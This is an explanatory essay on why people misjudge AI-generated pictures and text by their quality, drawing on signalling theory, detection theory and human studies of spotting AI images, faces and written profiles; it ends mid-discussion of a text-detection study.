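# Why people misjudge AI content when they go by its quality

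## How quality can reveal who made something, and when it stops doing so

Generative AI systems produce pictures, video, sound and text on request. Their output circulates alongside people's work, often without a label, so anyone who wants to know which is which usually has to guess. Many people guess from how well the work is made.

A quality tell is a feature of a thing's workmanship, such as a flaw, a blur, a typo or unusual polish, that people take as evidence of who or what made it. Two opposite rules based on quality tells are in common use. Under the flaw rule, people take errors as a sign of AI, for example when a hand in a picture has six fingers or the lettering on a shop sign is gibberish. Under the polish rule, they suspect AI because there are too few errors, as when the skin in a picture is too smooth or a colleague who cannot spell sends an email with no mistakes.

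Neither rule is foolish. A quality tell is good evidence when the feature is much more common or much rarer in machine-made things than in human ones. But that difference can shrink or even reverse, and a viewer can't tell that it has by looking at the picture. Signalling theory, which economists and biologists have developed since the 1970s, explains what keeps such a difference stable. Detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, gives a way to measure how useful the difference is for telling machine-made things from human ones.

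### The cost of a good letter

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. Because jobs take time to learn, the employer does not find out immediately after hiring either, so Spence compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer can, however, observe other facts about the applicant. Spence used "indices" for those the applicant cannot control, such as age, and "signals" for those the applicant can change by spending money or time or enduring strain, such as education. "Signal" now usually has a broader meaning and refers to any observable feature that a receiver uses to infer something hidden about the sender.

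Spence's central point was that a signal can sort applicants only if it costs the more able ones less. If it costs everyone the same, they all face the same trade-off and make the same choice, so the employer learns nothing.

Suppose any applicant would spend up to five hours of effort to be hired, and the employer hires people who send a good letter. Writing one takes a strong candidate three hours and a weak candidate eight. Only strong candidates will write one, so the employer hires only strong candidates, even if letter-writing has nothing to do with the job. This is a separating outcome, in which different kinds of sender behave differently, so the signal reveals which kind sent it.

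Then a tool cuts the time needed to write a good letter to 0.2 hours, or twelve minutes, for both kinds of applicant. Each now gains 4.8 hours by writing one, so both do. This is a pooling outcome, in which different kinds of sender behave alike and the signal carries no information. If a third of the applicants are strong, a third of the good letters come from strong applicants, so a good letter no longer helps the employer identify them. Real cover letters have been changing in this way since chatbots arrived, with the average letter getting better but becoming useless for hiring.

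For letters to sort candidates, they must take weak candidates longer to write than strong ones, and the value of the job, measured in hours of work, must fall between the two times. Suppose a different tool makes everyone ten times faster, so that the letter takes the strong candidate 0.3 hours and the weak one 0.8. The weak candidate still needs more time, but both write because the job is worth five hours of work to them. The employer can make the letters sort people again by asking for ten times as much writing, which brings the times back to three hours and eight. This doesn't work with the tool that lets anyone write a letter in 0.2 hours. Everybody would send twenty letters, which take four hours, and nobody would send thirty, which take six.

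Spence's own, slightly more general example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit and the other 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least a threshold amount of education, y\*, belongs to the more productive group, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. The less productive group gets no education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive group gets y\* if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions, so the employer's belief comes true. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 increases what the more productive group pays for education without improving the sorting.

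The same set-up also has pooling outcomes. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and the employer believes that people below the education threshold are certainly unproductive while those who reach it are the usual mix of both groups. The employer then pays 1 to people below the threshold and 1.5 to those who reach it. If reaching the threshold costs everyone less than the 0.5 it gains them, they all get the education and the employer learns nothing from it. The requirement still persists, because anyone who skipped it would be worse off. Spence concluded that a job can have a stable prerequisite that conveys no information.

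Spence's employer eventually sees how new hires work and revises the belief that guided the hiring. Someone who scrolls past a picture and decides it is fake usually never finds out whether they were right. Spence noticed a milder version of this problem in the job market, where employers get no evidence against a belief about applicants who never turn up. People judging pictures get much less feedback, so a rule such as "bad hands mean AI" can easily persist after it stops being true.

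### Does an honest signal have to be expensive?

Biologists faced the same problem with animals. A peahen does better with a healthy mate but cannot inspect his health directly, and every peacock gains by seeming healthy. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) proposed that the peacock's tail is a reliable guide to his health because it is a burden. Bright plumes attract predators and long ones make escape harder, so a male that survives with them has passed a test of his health. Zahavi called such a trait a handicap.

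Critics soon objected, and the first mathematical versions of the idea did not work. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, then produced one that did. Each male in the model has a fixed, hidden quality, q, and chooses a level of advertising, a. Females see only the advertising and use it to infer his quality, p. The male's fitness, w(a, p, q), depends on all three. Grafen assumed that advertising lowers fitness, that higher perceived quality raises it, and that better males lose less fitness from a little more advertising, relative to what they gain from seeming a little better. Under those assumptions there is a stable state in which better males advertise more and females infer quality correctly. Grafen also showed that if a system is stable, seeming better raises fitness, and better males advertise more, then advertising must lower fitness and must burden worse males more.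 The signal fails if advertising is no burden or if it burdens good and bad males equally, and the twelve-minute letter fails the employer in the second way.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that a signal is honest when a cheat would lose more than he would gain by sending it, and that sacrifice by truthful senders is neither necessary nor sufficient. Grafen presented his model as a vindication of Zahavi, which suggests that the sacrifice itself makes a signal honest. Penn and Számadó consider this a misreading that became textbook doctrine. On their account, Grafen's model contains no waste, because each male invests the amount that most benefits a male in his condition, and males in better condition benefit from investing more. They also repeat an early objection by the biologist Richard Dawkins that if handicaps were good advertisements because they are handicaps,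 evolution should have produced males with one leg and one eye.

The letters show why they are right. Weak candidates would still avoid spending eight hours on a letter for a job worth five, even if strong candidates could write a good one in no time instead of three hours, or enjoyed writing it. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that the cost to honest senders at a stable outcome can take any value, including zero or a negative one.

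In an experiment reported in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), 196 students in Budapest played a game in which the computer secretly made each sender high-quality or low-quality. The sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a prize. The prize was worth 1,200 forints to the sender, and the receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Depending on the version, high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger symbol, paid nothing, or received a bonus of 100. Separately, the experimenters varied how much more the stronger symbol cost than the weaker one. The difference was zero for everyone in one version and 1,500 forints for everyone in another. In the version meant to separate the senders, it was 1,500 for low-quality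 senders and 200 for high-quality ones.

Signals were honest 71% of the time in that last version, compared with 49% when there was no extra cost and 56% when all senders paid the same extra cost. Changing what high-quality senders paid made no significant difference, with honesty at 57% to 60% in each case. Even when faking cost more than the prize, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. The games lasted just twenty rounds.

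Grafen's later work has moved in the same direction. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, find that honest signals can have almost no cost when faking them would be costly, and become extravagant when faking costs little. As the difference in cost between good and bad males shrinks towards zero, the good males have to exaggerate without limit to stay distinguishable. The employer's demand for ten times as much writing is an example of this. They keep the handicap as one end of a continuum, whereas Penn and Számadó would drop the idea. Both sides agree on the role of the cost of faking, which is the cost of producing the signal for a sender who lacks the hidden quality, and this is the part that matters for quality tells.

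A photograph of a hand shows five fingers without any extra effort from the photographer. Correct hands were a good sign of a real photograph as long as image generators could produce them only by luck or after tedious retouching. The sign weakens as correct hands become easier to generate.

The polish rule was weaker from the start. People who use it treat roughness as a sign that a human made something, but roughness has hardly ever been hard to fake. Anyone can add a typo, and makers of fake video can blur a clip. Such work is deliberately crude, meaning that somebody has made or altered it to look worse than they could manage. The rule has therefore depended mostly on makers of AI content having no reason to fake roughness.

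### Artefacts and other accidents

The letter-writer means to impress the employer, but a malformed hand is a mistake. Biologists call the first kind of evidence a signal and the second a cue. Biernaskie and colleagues define a cue as a trait that has not evolved to convey information. *The Indexical Voice*, an account of vocal communication in humans and other primates, distinguishes information "given" from information "given off"; a loud voice, for example, may imply strength without the speaker intending it to. According to *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals*, the colour and scent of a flower generally count as signals because they evolved through their effect on pollinators, while pollinators may also find flowers by cues, which are traits that evolved for some other reason.

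An artefact is an unintended error left by a generator, such as a malformed hand or an object that moves impossibly. It is a cue, and it appeals as evidence partly because people reasonably trust accidental information more than what someone has arranged for them to see. An artefact can look like one of Spence's indices, a fact about the sender that the sender cannot change.

But such a cue works only until someone learns to remove or imitate it. Once viewers judge pictures by the hands, anyone who wants an AI picture to pass as a photograph has a reason to get the hands right. The developer can train the next version on better examples, and the user can make twenty pictures and keep the one that came out right, which takes no skill. People can also add cues to mislead. A writer who knows that readers associate typos with people can have a machine put some in, and someone who wants a genuine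 photograph dismissed as AI could edit a sixth finger onto a bystander.

The more people rely on quality to tell who made something, the more a forger gains by controlling it. Something similar happens in evolution. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the current theory that many signalling systems grew out of existing cues. A poisonous animal's warning colours, for example, help both parties, because the prey survives and the predator avoids a bad meal. When such a signal is very useful, a third species often evolves to look like the poisonous one and gets the protection without the poison. These mimics are a threat only because predators pay attention to the colours.

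The change from separating to pooling can be partial. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, distinguish outcomes in which every condition of the sender produces its own signal from partly pooling ones, in which only some conditions share a signal. They then measured begging in starling chicks, which beg harder the longer they have gone without food. The display is honest in that sense, but posture and calls together removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about how long a chick had gone unfed, and begging reliably separated only the extremes of hunger. Similarly, even if AI pictures still contain more errors than photographs, those errors can be almost useless for judging whether a single picture is AI-made.

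### Counting hits and false alarms

Measuring that usefulness takes more than one number. When someone sorts items into "AI" and "real", there are two ways of being right and two of being wrong. Calling an AI item AI is a hit and calling it real is a miss. Calling a real item AI is a false alarm, and calling it real is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of AI items called AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human-made or real items called AI. (Detection theorists also say "signal" for the thing an observer is trying to detect, here an AI item. That is a separate use of the word from Spence's.)

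A hypothetical viewer judges 200 items, half of them AI-made, and always calls an item AI if it has a visible flaw and real if it doesn't. At first, 60% of the AI items have flaws, as do 10% of the real ones, because photographers also crop out fingers and catch people at odd angles. Later the generators improve, and only 12% of the AI items have flaws.

| | Flaws in 60% of AI items | Flaws in 12% of AI items |
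|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 100 AI items) | 60 | 12 |
| Misses | 40 | 88 |
| False alarms (of 100 real items) | 10 | 10 |
| Correct rejections | 90 | 90 |
| Right answers (of 200) | 150, or 75% | 102, or 51% |

Guessing would score 50% when half the items are AI-made and the answer is yes or no. The flaw rule has gone from clearly useful to worthless, although the viewer applies it as before and the real pictures have not changed. Flaws have also lost most of their value as evidence that an item is AI-made. In the earlier period, 60 of the 70 flawed items were AI-made (86%), compared with 12 of 22 (55%) in the later one.

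A hit rate alone doesn't show how well someone can recognize AI content. Somebody who calls everything AI has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100% and a score of 50%. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same point about attention research, where decades of studies recorded how often people noticed a rare event and treated a fall in that number as a fall in perception, when it could equally have been growing caution. Detection theory separates these explanations by distinguishing sensitivity, which is how far apart the two kinds of item are in the observer's evidence, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before saying yes. Declining sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both.

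*Mistaking imagination for reality* gives the usual formula for sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate, FA is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. In the example, d′ falls from about 1.5 to about 0.1. At zero, the observer cannot tell the two kinds apart.

Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the item, and it changes with circumstances. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that, in detection theory, a person's criterion for choosing an answer depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A moderator who is blamed for every fake that slips through will call more things AI than a picture editor who is afraid of accusing a colleague, though the two may be equally good at telling AI content from human work. Expectations also affect the bias. *Adding noise can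 reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance* describes an experiment that deliberately produced a bias by showing people one of two categories of letter 80% of the time.

Bias can keep people from noticing that a tell has stopped working. Suppose a viewer reads that AI pictures are everywhere and begins to count smaller oddities, such as a strange shadow or a stiff smile, as flaws. Hits rise from 12% to 40%, and false alarms rise from 10% to 38%. The viewer now catches more than three times as many fakes but is still right 51% of the time.

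The base rate, meaning the share of AI-made items among all the items a person meets, affects how strongly a flaw suggests that an item is AI-made. When the flaw rule worked well, flaws appeared in 60% of AI items and 10% of real ones. If only 50 of 1,000 items are AI-made, the rule at those rates flags 30 of them and 95 real items, so about three out of four accusations are wrong. It correctly classifies 88.5% of items, but calling every item real would be correct for 95%. If 900 of the 1,000 are AI-made and only 12% of those have flaws, the rule correctly classifies 108 AI items and 90 real ones, which is under 20% of the total.

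These sums also show how the polish rule can become more accurate than the flaw rule. If generators keep improving until 4% of AI items have flaws while 10% of real ones still do, and half the items are AI-made, the flaw rule is right 47% of the time and the polish rule, "no flaws, so it is AI", is right 53% of the time. Makers then have a reason to add flaws deliberately. If they do so until 30% of their output is flawed, the polish rule's accuracy drops to 40% and the flaw rule's climbs back to 60%, even though the generators have not got any worse.

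## AI-generated photographs and the disappearance of visible errors

The best-known early text-to-image generators, Midjourney and DALL-E, opened to the public in 2022. Their pictures of people often had extra fingers, merged limbs or meaningless lettering, so looking for flaws was a fairly good way to identify them. It works much less well now, and researchers have since run enough tests to show roughly why.

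*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. As worded, these figures are the share of AI images that people correctly called AI, so part of the drop could come from people becoming more reluctant to call a picture AI. Das describes 54% as close to chance, which is right if the same people would also call about half of all real photographs AI. If they called only 20% of real photographs AI, they would be right about two-thirds of the time on an equal mix of real and AI images.

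In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Microsoft researchers Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from their online game, the Real or Not Quiz, which showed players a random mixture of real and AI-generated images. The players, more than 12,500 people around the world, were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and had much more trouble with natural and urban landscapes. According to PetaPixel's news report on the quiz, *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), some of the hardest pictures were real photographs that looked odd, for example because of unusual lighting. A player who judges by visible flaws will call such a photograph AI.

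An average like 62% can hide big differences between generators. For *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors in April 2025. Half were real photographs from free stock libraries, and the other half came in equal numbers from five generators. Participants were right 63.7% of the time overall, recognising about 68% of the AI images and 59% of the real photographs.

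The share of AI-generated pictures that participants correctly identified ranged from 87% for the generator Kolors to 29% for FLUX.1-dev. Participants also called 41% of the real photographs AI, so they were more suspicious of real photographs than of FLUX.1-dev's pictures. Their average confidence was almost as high for FLUX.1-dev's pictures (65 out of 100) as for Kolors's (71), and with FLUX.1-dev their accuracy fell as their confidence rose.

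The 29% comes from only five pictures, though, and Högemann and colleagues found that differences between pictures accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether an answer was right, while differences between participants accounted for less than 1%. By their estimate, the 5,200 answers carried about as much information as 197 independent ones. Five other pictures from FLUX.1-dev might have given a rather different figure. Participants recognised 74% of the pictures from its sister model, FLUX.1-schnell.

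### Five kinds of error

The fullest account of what viewers can still find wrong in such pictures comes from Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. Diffusion models, the main type of image generator in recent years, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The researchers sorted the artefacts they found in pictures of people into five kinds:

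- Anatomical implausibilities are mistakes in bodies, such as missing or extra fingers, an overlong neck, or limbs that merge with somebody else's.
- Stylistic artefacts concern the look of the picture. Skin may be waxy or glossy, hair too soft, the lighting like a film still, or one part so much sharper than the rest that it seems to come from another scene.
- Functional implausibilities are objects that could not work or that nobody would use that way, such as a guitar with slack strings, a backpack strap that turns into the jacket beneath it, or gibberish printed on a shirt.
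- Violations of physics include shadows that fall in different directions and a mirror that reflects a face at the wrong angle.
- Sociocultural implausibilities are scenes that the society in question would be unlikely to produce, such as people in swimsuits at a funeral, or Ukrainian servicemen in white shirts and hats that don't match their uniform.

Some of these, such as flawless skin and dramatic lighting, fall under the polish rule and are not mistakes in the ordinary sense. Good studio photographers work hard to achieve both. Sociocultural errors often have nothing to do with workmanship. To spot them, a viewer has to know what the uniform looks like, or that a politician was never arrested, and can't learn either by examining the image more closely.

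To measure how well people use such signs, Kamali and colleagues put 149 real photographs and 450 AI-generated ones from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion on a public website. Between February and June 2024, they collected about 540,000 judgments from more than 37,000 visitors, who correctly identified 76% of the AI pictures and 74% of the real ones. "It's halfway between random guessing and perfect identification," says Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, in *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*, an article in Kellogg Insight, which is published by his business school. AI pictures of the time were a little easier to recognise than these figures suggest, because the researchers left out any picture that more than 90% of visitors had judged correctly, which removed 68 AI pictures and only four real ones.

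The difference between 68 and four follows from how the flaw rule works. A visible error, such as a hand with six fingers, can show that a picture is fake, but the absence of errors doesn't show that it is real. Visitors recognised a few AI pictures almost every time, while their accuracy on individual real photographs ranged from 28% to 92%. They were also biased towards calling pictures fake, and did so 63% of the time at the start, but this bias shrank after a few images.

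Visitors' accuracy differed by less than five percentage points across types of scene. They recognised 72.7% of AI portraits, 77.2% of full-length pictures of one person, 76.2% of posed groups and 73.4% of candid groups. Portraits usually have a blurred background and a simple pose, which leave fewer places for errors, and 16% of them were among the hardest tenth of pictures to judge, compared with 3% of posed groups. But more detail does not always mean more errors to find, since candid groups were nearly as hard as portraits. The Microsoft players found portraits the easiest, but they were comparing them with landscapes, which have no hands or faces.

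Kamali and colleagues also report that the time allowed for viewing a picture played a significant part in accuracy. After the first five pictures, the website gave each visitor a randomly chosen limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), a smaller experiment, found that quick answers were close to random, while slower ones were right more often, especially those that took more than about 15 seconds. Participants chose their own pace, so part of the effect may come from careful people being both slower and more accurate. They spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each picture, much longer than someone scrolling through a feed does.

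### The pictures people choose to post

Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 pictures and kept 450 that did not look AI-generated at first glance. To find out how much this selection mattered, they ran a second phase in which they showed 482 unselected pictures to almost 3,800 people. They had generated at least 11 of these for each of 39 prompts, the written descriptions that a generator works from. They concluded that human selection makes a real difference to how convincing the pictures are, and that the generators of 2024 could not have produced large numbers of convincing photographs without it.

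Suppose 60% of the pictures a generator makes have a visible flaw, and someone makes four from the same prompt and posts a clean one if there is one. All four will be flawed only 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so 13% of the posted pictures will have flaws. Choosing among four pictures lowers the accuracy of the flaw rule from 75% to about 51%, as better generators did in the earlier example, even though the generator is the same. With eleven attempts, fewer than one posted picture in 200 would be flawed.

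With real prompts, some scenes come out with visible errors nearly every time. Kamali and colleagues found it hard to get versions of some of their pictures without such errors, particularly those that weren't portraits. But a person who wants to fool others can choose an easier scene.

Pictures from social media fit this explanation. For *Crafting Synthetic Realities*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2024) collected pictures from Instagram and Twitter accounts that regularly posted AI-generated images between July 2022 and August 2023, when the tools were new. Trained coders found an error of anatomy, function or physics in fewer than 9% of the 3,643 pictures that looked like photographs, and more than four-fifths of the flawed pictures had anatomical errors. The accounts mostly presented their pictures as AI-made, so they had no need to hide it and presumably dropped the bad ones just because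 they were bad.

The flaws may have been rare, but viewers would soon have recognised many of the pictures as AI-generated. Around 60% combined things that don't go together, like Pope Francis on a skateboard or an old woman beside a dragon, and most had professional-looking light and staging. Viewers would have been relying more on the subject or the polish than on errors to recognise pictures like these.

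Pavão's experiment used 60 real photographs of men and women and 60 AI counterparts from Midjourney v7, a 2025 version. For each real photograph, Pavão gave Midjourney the original caption as a prompt, ran it several times and kept the most realistic result, reasoning that people who share such pictures do the same. The 165 participants identified the photographs correctly as real or AI-generated 54% of the time, doing slightly better on the real ones (56%) than on the AI ones (52%).

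Högemann and colleagues also picked their AI images by hand. The table compares the three experiments. It includes d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero when people cannot tell AI images from real photographs, calculated from the average rates.

| Experiment | Pictures | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | People, generators of 2023–24 | 76% | 26% | 1.3 |
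| Högemann and colleagues | Scenery and buildings, five generators | 68% | 41% | 0.7 |
| Högemann and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev only | Scenery and buildings | 29% | 41% | −0.3 |
| Pavão | People, Midjourney v7 | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |

The experiments can't show a trend by themselves, because each used different volunteers, real photographs and standards for a good fake. But the experiments in the top and bottom rows both used hand-picked pictures of people, and Midjourney made many of the fakes in the top row and all of those in the bottom row. The fall from 1.3 to 0.2 is large and agrees with the decline Das reports.

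It is harder to say how convincing the AI pictures in an ordinary feed are. Some people post only their best results, which makes posted pictures more convincing than typical output, but many others post the first picture they get. Someone who notices only the careless ones will conclude that AI pictures are easy to spot. Pavão suspects that people overrate their ability to spot fakes because they remember the ones they caught and never hear about the ones they missed.

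### Faces that look more real than real ones

Image generators could make convincing faces before they could make convincing street scenes. The early successes came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. StyleGAN2, which the chip company NVIDIA released in 2020, became the standard source of synthetic faces for psychologists.

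In Nightingale and Farid (2022), 315 people sorted synthetic faces from real ones and were right 48.2% of the time, according to Högemann and colleagues. Participants in the same research rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy than the real ones. *Is this real?*, a review by Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), reports that several other groups later found that people judged synthetic faces to be real more often than they did real faces. One of these groups, Miller and colleagues (2023), found the effect for white faces.

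Psychologists call it hyperrealism when people judge AI images to be real more often than real photographs. In signal detection terms, d′ is below zero, as it was for FLUX.1-dev's landscapes. People who are reliably wrong must be responding to a real difference between the two kinds of image but taking it as evidence for the wrong answer.

The difference seems to be that synthetic faces are unusually average. Macdonald (2026) explains in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* that a generator composes a new face partly from patterns shared by the millions of faces in its training data, rather than copying one of them, so the result drifts towards the average. Viewers probably judge a face partly by how closely it resembles the many they have seen. A face near the average looks familiar, which they take as a sign that it is real. Real people's crooked noses and uneven eyes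 look slightly off by comparison.

These experiments also depend on how the faces were selected. To make their 300 synthetic faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues generated a much larger number with StyleGAN2 and removed those with warping and similar errors. Hyperrealism is therefore a finding about good synthetic faces from one family of generators, and later generators behave differently.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared five image generators. Each of the 524 participants judged faces from one generator, mixed with real photographs from Flickr. Before any training, and looking at one face at a time, participants who saw StyleGAN2 faces were correct about 57% of the time. Accuracy was 65% for StyleGAN3 (2021) and 72% for GRAM-HD (2023), which is also a GAN. It was 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024), a diffusion model, and 78% for the image generator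 that OpenAI offered through GPT-5 in 2025. Faces from the two newest generators were the easiest to detect.

Errors cannot explain this, because the newest faces had fewer of them. Guo and colleagues had annotators examine 100 faces from each generator. More than half of the StyleGAN2 faces with earrings or glasses had a mismatch between left and right. Annotators found no such mismatch in the GPT-5 faces, nor any malformed teeth or ears. But more than half of the faces from GPT-5 and from Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked too perfect, which the annotators never recorded for a GAN face. An untrained viewer notices this look at once, without having to inspect small details such as earlobes.

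In this experiment the polish rule worked better than the flaw rule, but the choice of real photographs may have helped, because idealised portraits stand out among ordinary Flickr portraits. Högemann and colleagues took their real landscapes and interiors from stock libraries, where pictures tend to be attractive and well lit, and participants wrongly called 41% of these photographs AI. Several participants described the newer AI images as "too perfect", and a good stock photograph could look that way too.

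A generator's default style is also easy to change. In one series of pictures of Barack Obama, Kamali and colleagues went from an obviously AI-generated portrait to a plausible one by adding phrases such as "shot on Kodak" and "grainy" to the prompt. With Stable Diffusion, they used add-on software to give people wrinkles and imitate phone snapshots. GPT-5's default faces may be easy to recognise as AI-generated mainly because the prompts didn't ask for plainer ones.

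### Learning to spot them

Distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have largely disappeared as signs of AI, according to an expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?*. Lessons that teach people to look for these errors will therefore go out of date. In 2022, Nightingale and Farid used such training to raise accuracy on StyleGAN2 faces from 48% to 59%, but Guo and colleagues cite a study in which participants who knew about the visible errors barely improved.

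In 2026 a group led by Amy Dawel of the Australian National University instead taught participants to attend to six qualities of the whole face. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. According to Macdonald, Dawel reasoned that the AI is getting too good and that "fraudsters may avoid using pictures with obvious flaws anyway", which is the selection argument again. After the training, participants' ability to spot an AI face almost doubled.

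This is the best evidence that people can still learn to detect AI faces by eye. A share that nearly doubles must have started at about 50% or lower, since it cannot pass 100%, and that fits hyperrealism well. People who already respond to averageness but take it as a sign of a real person need only learn that it suggests AI, so a short lesson could help a lot. However, the gain is in spotting AI faces. People who have just learned six signs of AI may also mistake more real faces for AI, especially good-looking ones with regular features, and the value of the training depends on how often that happens too.

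Guo and colleagues tested training on both kinds of face. One group watched a five-minute video on the errors of all five generators, with ten practice questions. The other group watched a video of one to three minutes, with five questions, on only the generator whose faces they would judge. The table gives the share of right answers on single faces, real and synthetic together, before and after the training.

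| Generator | General lesson: before | After | Lesson on this generator: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

The specific lesson brought larger gains than the general one for every generator except StyleGAN2, where the gains were almost equal. The general lesson did not help people judging faces from GPT-5, and it made people worse at judging faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Guo and colleagues think its advice suited Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces poorly. Untrained viewers did well by going on the overall look, and a list of things to check may have distracted trained viewers from it.

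Some people may have a natural talent for spotting AI-generated photographs, and it might last longer than the benefit of a lesson. The evidence for such talent is mixed. Of about 15,000 visitors who judged at least ten pictures for Kamali and colleagues, 34% got nine or ten of the first ten right. Guessing would produce that result 1% of the time. But if every visitor had the same 75% chance of judging each picture correctly, about 24% would do as well by luck, so many of this group may have no special talent. In Pavão's study, scores had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, slightly more than the roughly 11 expected if all participants were equally able. In the study by Högemann and colleagues, differences between participants hardly mattered.

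Younger adults did better in two of the experiments, and in the study by Guo and colleagues the advantage of those aged 18 to 24 was clearest on the newer generators. Familiarity with the subject can also help. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues mention a study in which people used to looking at microscope images of tissue were better than others at telling artificial ones from genuine ones. In the study by Högemann and colleagues, experience with AI tools or work in visual media made no clear difference, and the participants who rated their own ability highest misjudged their accuracy the most. To find people who are reliably better, researchers would have to test the same individuals again on new pictures, preferably from a generator that did not exist during the first test.

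Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants five months after the lesson, and their accuracy had not dropped significantly. But each participant judged faces from the same generator as before, so the result shows that people remember what they learned but doesn't show how they would do with a generator they had never seen. The general lesson covered all five generators, yet it raised accuracy by about 5 to 11 points for the three GANs and failed for the two newer generators. A lesson that leaves out a generator is unlikely to do better on it, unless its faces happen to have the same telltale features as those the lesson covers. Dawel's six qualities have a better chance of working on new generators, because any generator that composes faces from common patterns will tend to produce average ones. They would still fail if a user asked for a lopsided face, or made a dozen faces and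 posted the least attractive.

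## Written text and shared but mistaken ideas of what sounds human

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting one word after another from patterns in a vast body of existing text. Their writing is mostly fluent, so readers find fewer glaring errors in it than viewers found in early AI pictures. Many readers still feel they can tell AI writing from a person's, and researchers have studied what they base this judgment on.

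Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) studied this problem in six experiments with about 4,600 people, reported in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They used self-descriptions, the short texts in which people introduce themselves in online profiles, because strangers rely on these when deciding whom to hire, date or stay with. They collected real ones from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru.com, then trained two language models of the time, GPT-2 and GPT-3, to write more. In the three main experiments, each participant read 12 or 16 profiles, knowing that AI had written some of them, and rated each on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

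Half the profiles were AI-written, and participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. Some of the people judging dating profiles could earn a $3 bonus for getting at least nine out of 12 right, and some of those judging freelancers' profiles learned after every answer whether it was correct. Neither group did better than participants without the bonus or feedback. People over 50 scored 53%, compared with 51% for younger people, and no group did much better than that.

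### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The participants agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random. Jakesch and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is zero when people agree only as often as chance predicts and one when they always agree. Kappa was 0.07, which means that two people reading the same profile gave the same verdict about 54% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is small, but across more than 50,000 judgments it is far too big to be luck.

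Strangers can agree like this only if something in the texts sways them in the same direction. If they had responded only to real differences between AI and human profiles, their accuracy would have risen too. It stayed near 50%, so they must have shared some beliefs about how AI writes, and the wrong ones must have cancelled out the right ones.

To find these beliefs, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their judgments. In a sample of 800 explanations, 40% referred to the content of the profile, 28% to its grammar and 24% to its tone. But people often don't know why they reached a decision, so the researchers also measured about 180 features of each profile. For the features a computer couldn't measure reliably, they had 1,300 other people mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They narrowed the features to 15 and worked out how each changed the odds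 that readers would suspect AI and the odds that AI had written the profile. The table gives ten of these features.

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers suspected AI | Change in the odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23.3% |
| Repetition | +8.3% | +47.0% |
| Conversational words | −5.3% | −10.2% |
| Grammatical problems | +4.8% | −14.9% |
| Rare word pairs | +4.2% | −33.4% |
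| Long words | +3.4% | −21.7% |
| Contractions | −5.3% | +13.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −7.5% | no clear change |
| Words about family | −9.0% | no clear change |
| Greater length | −9.6% | no clear change |

Readers were right to treat nonsense and repetition as signs of AI, though they gave repetition much less weight than it deserved. They took long words, rare word pairs, grammatical problems and contractions as evidence for the wrong source. Apart from nonsense, length and talk of family influenced them most, but neither helped them tell AI text from human writing.

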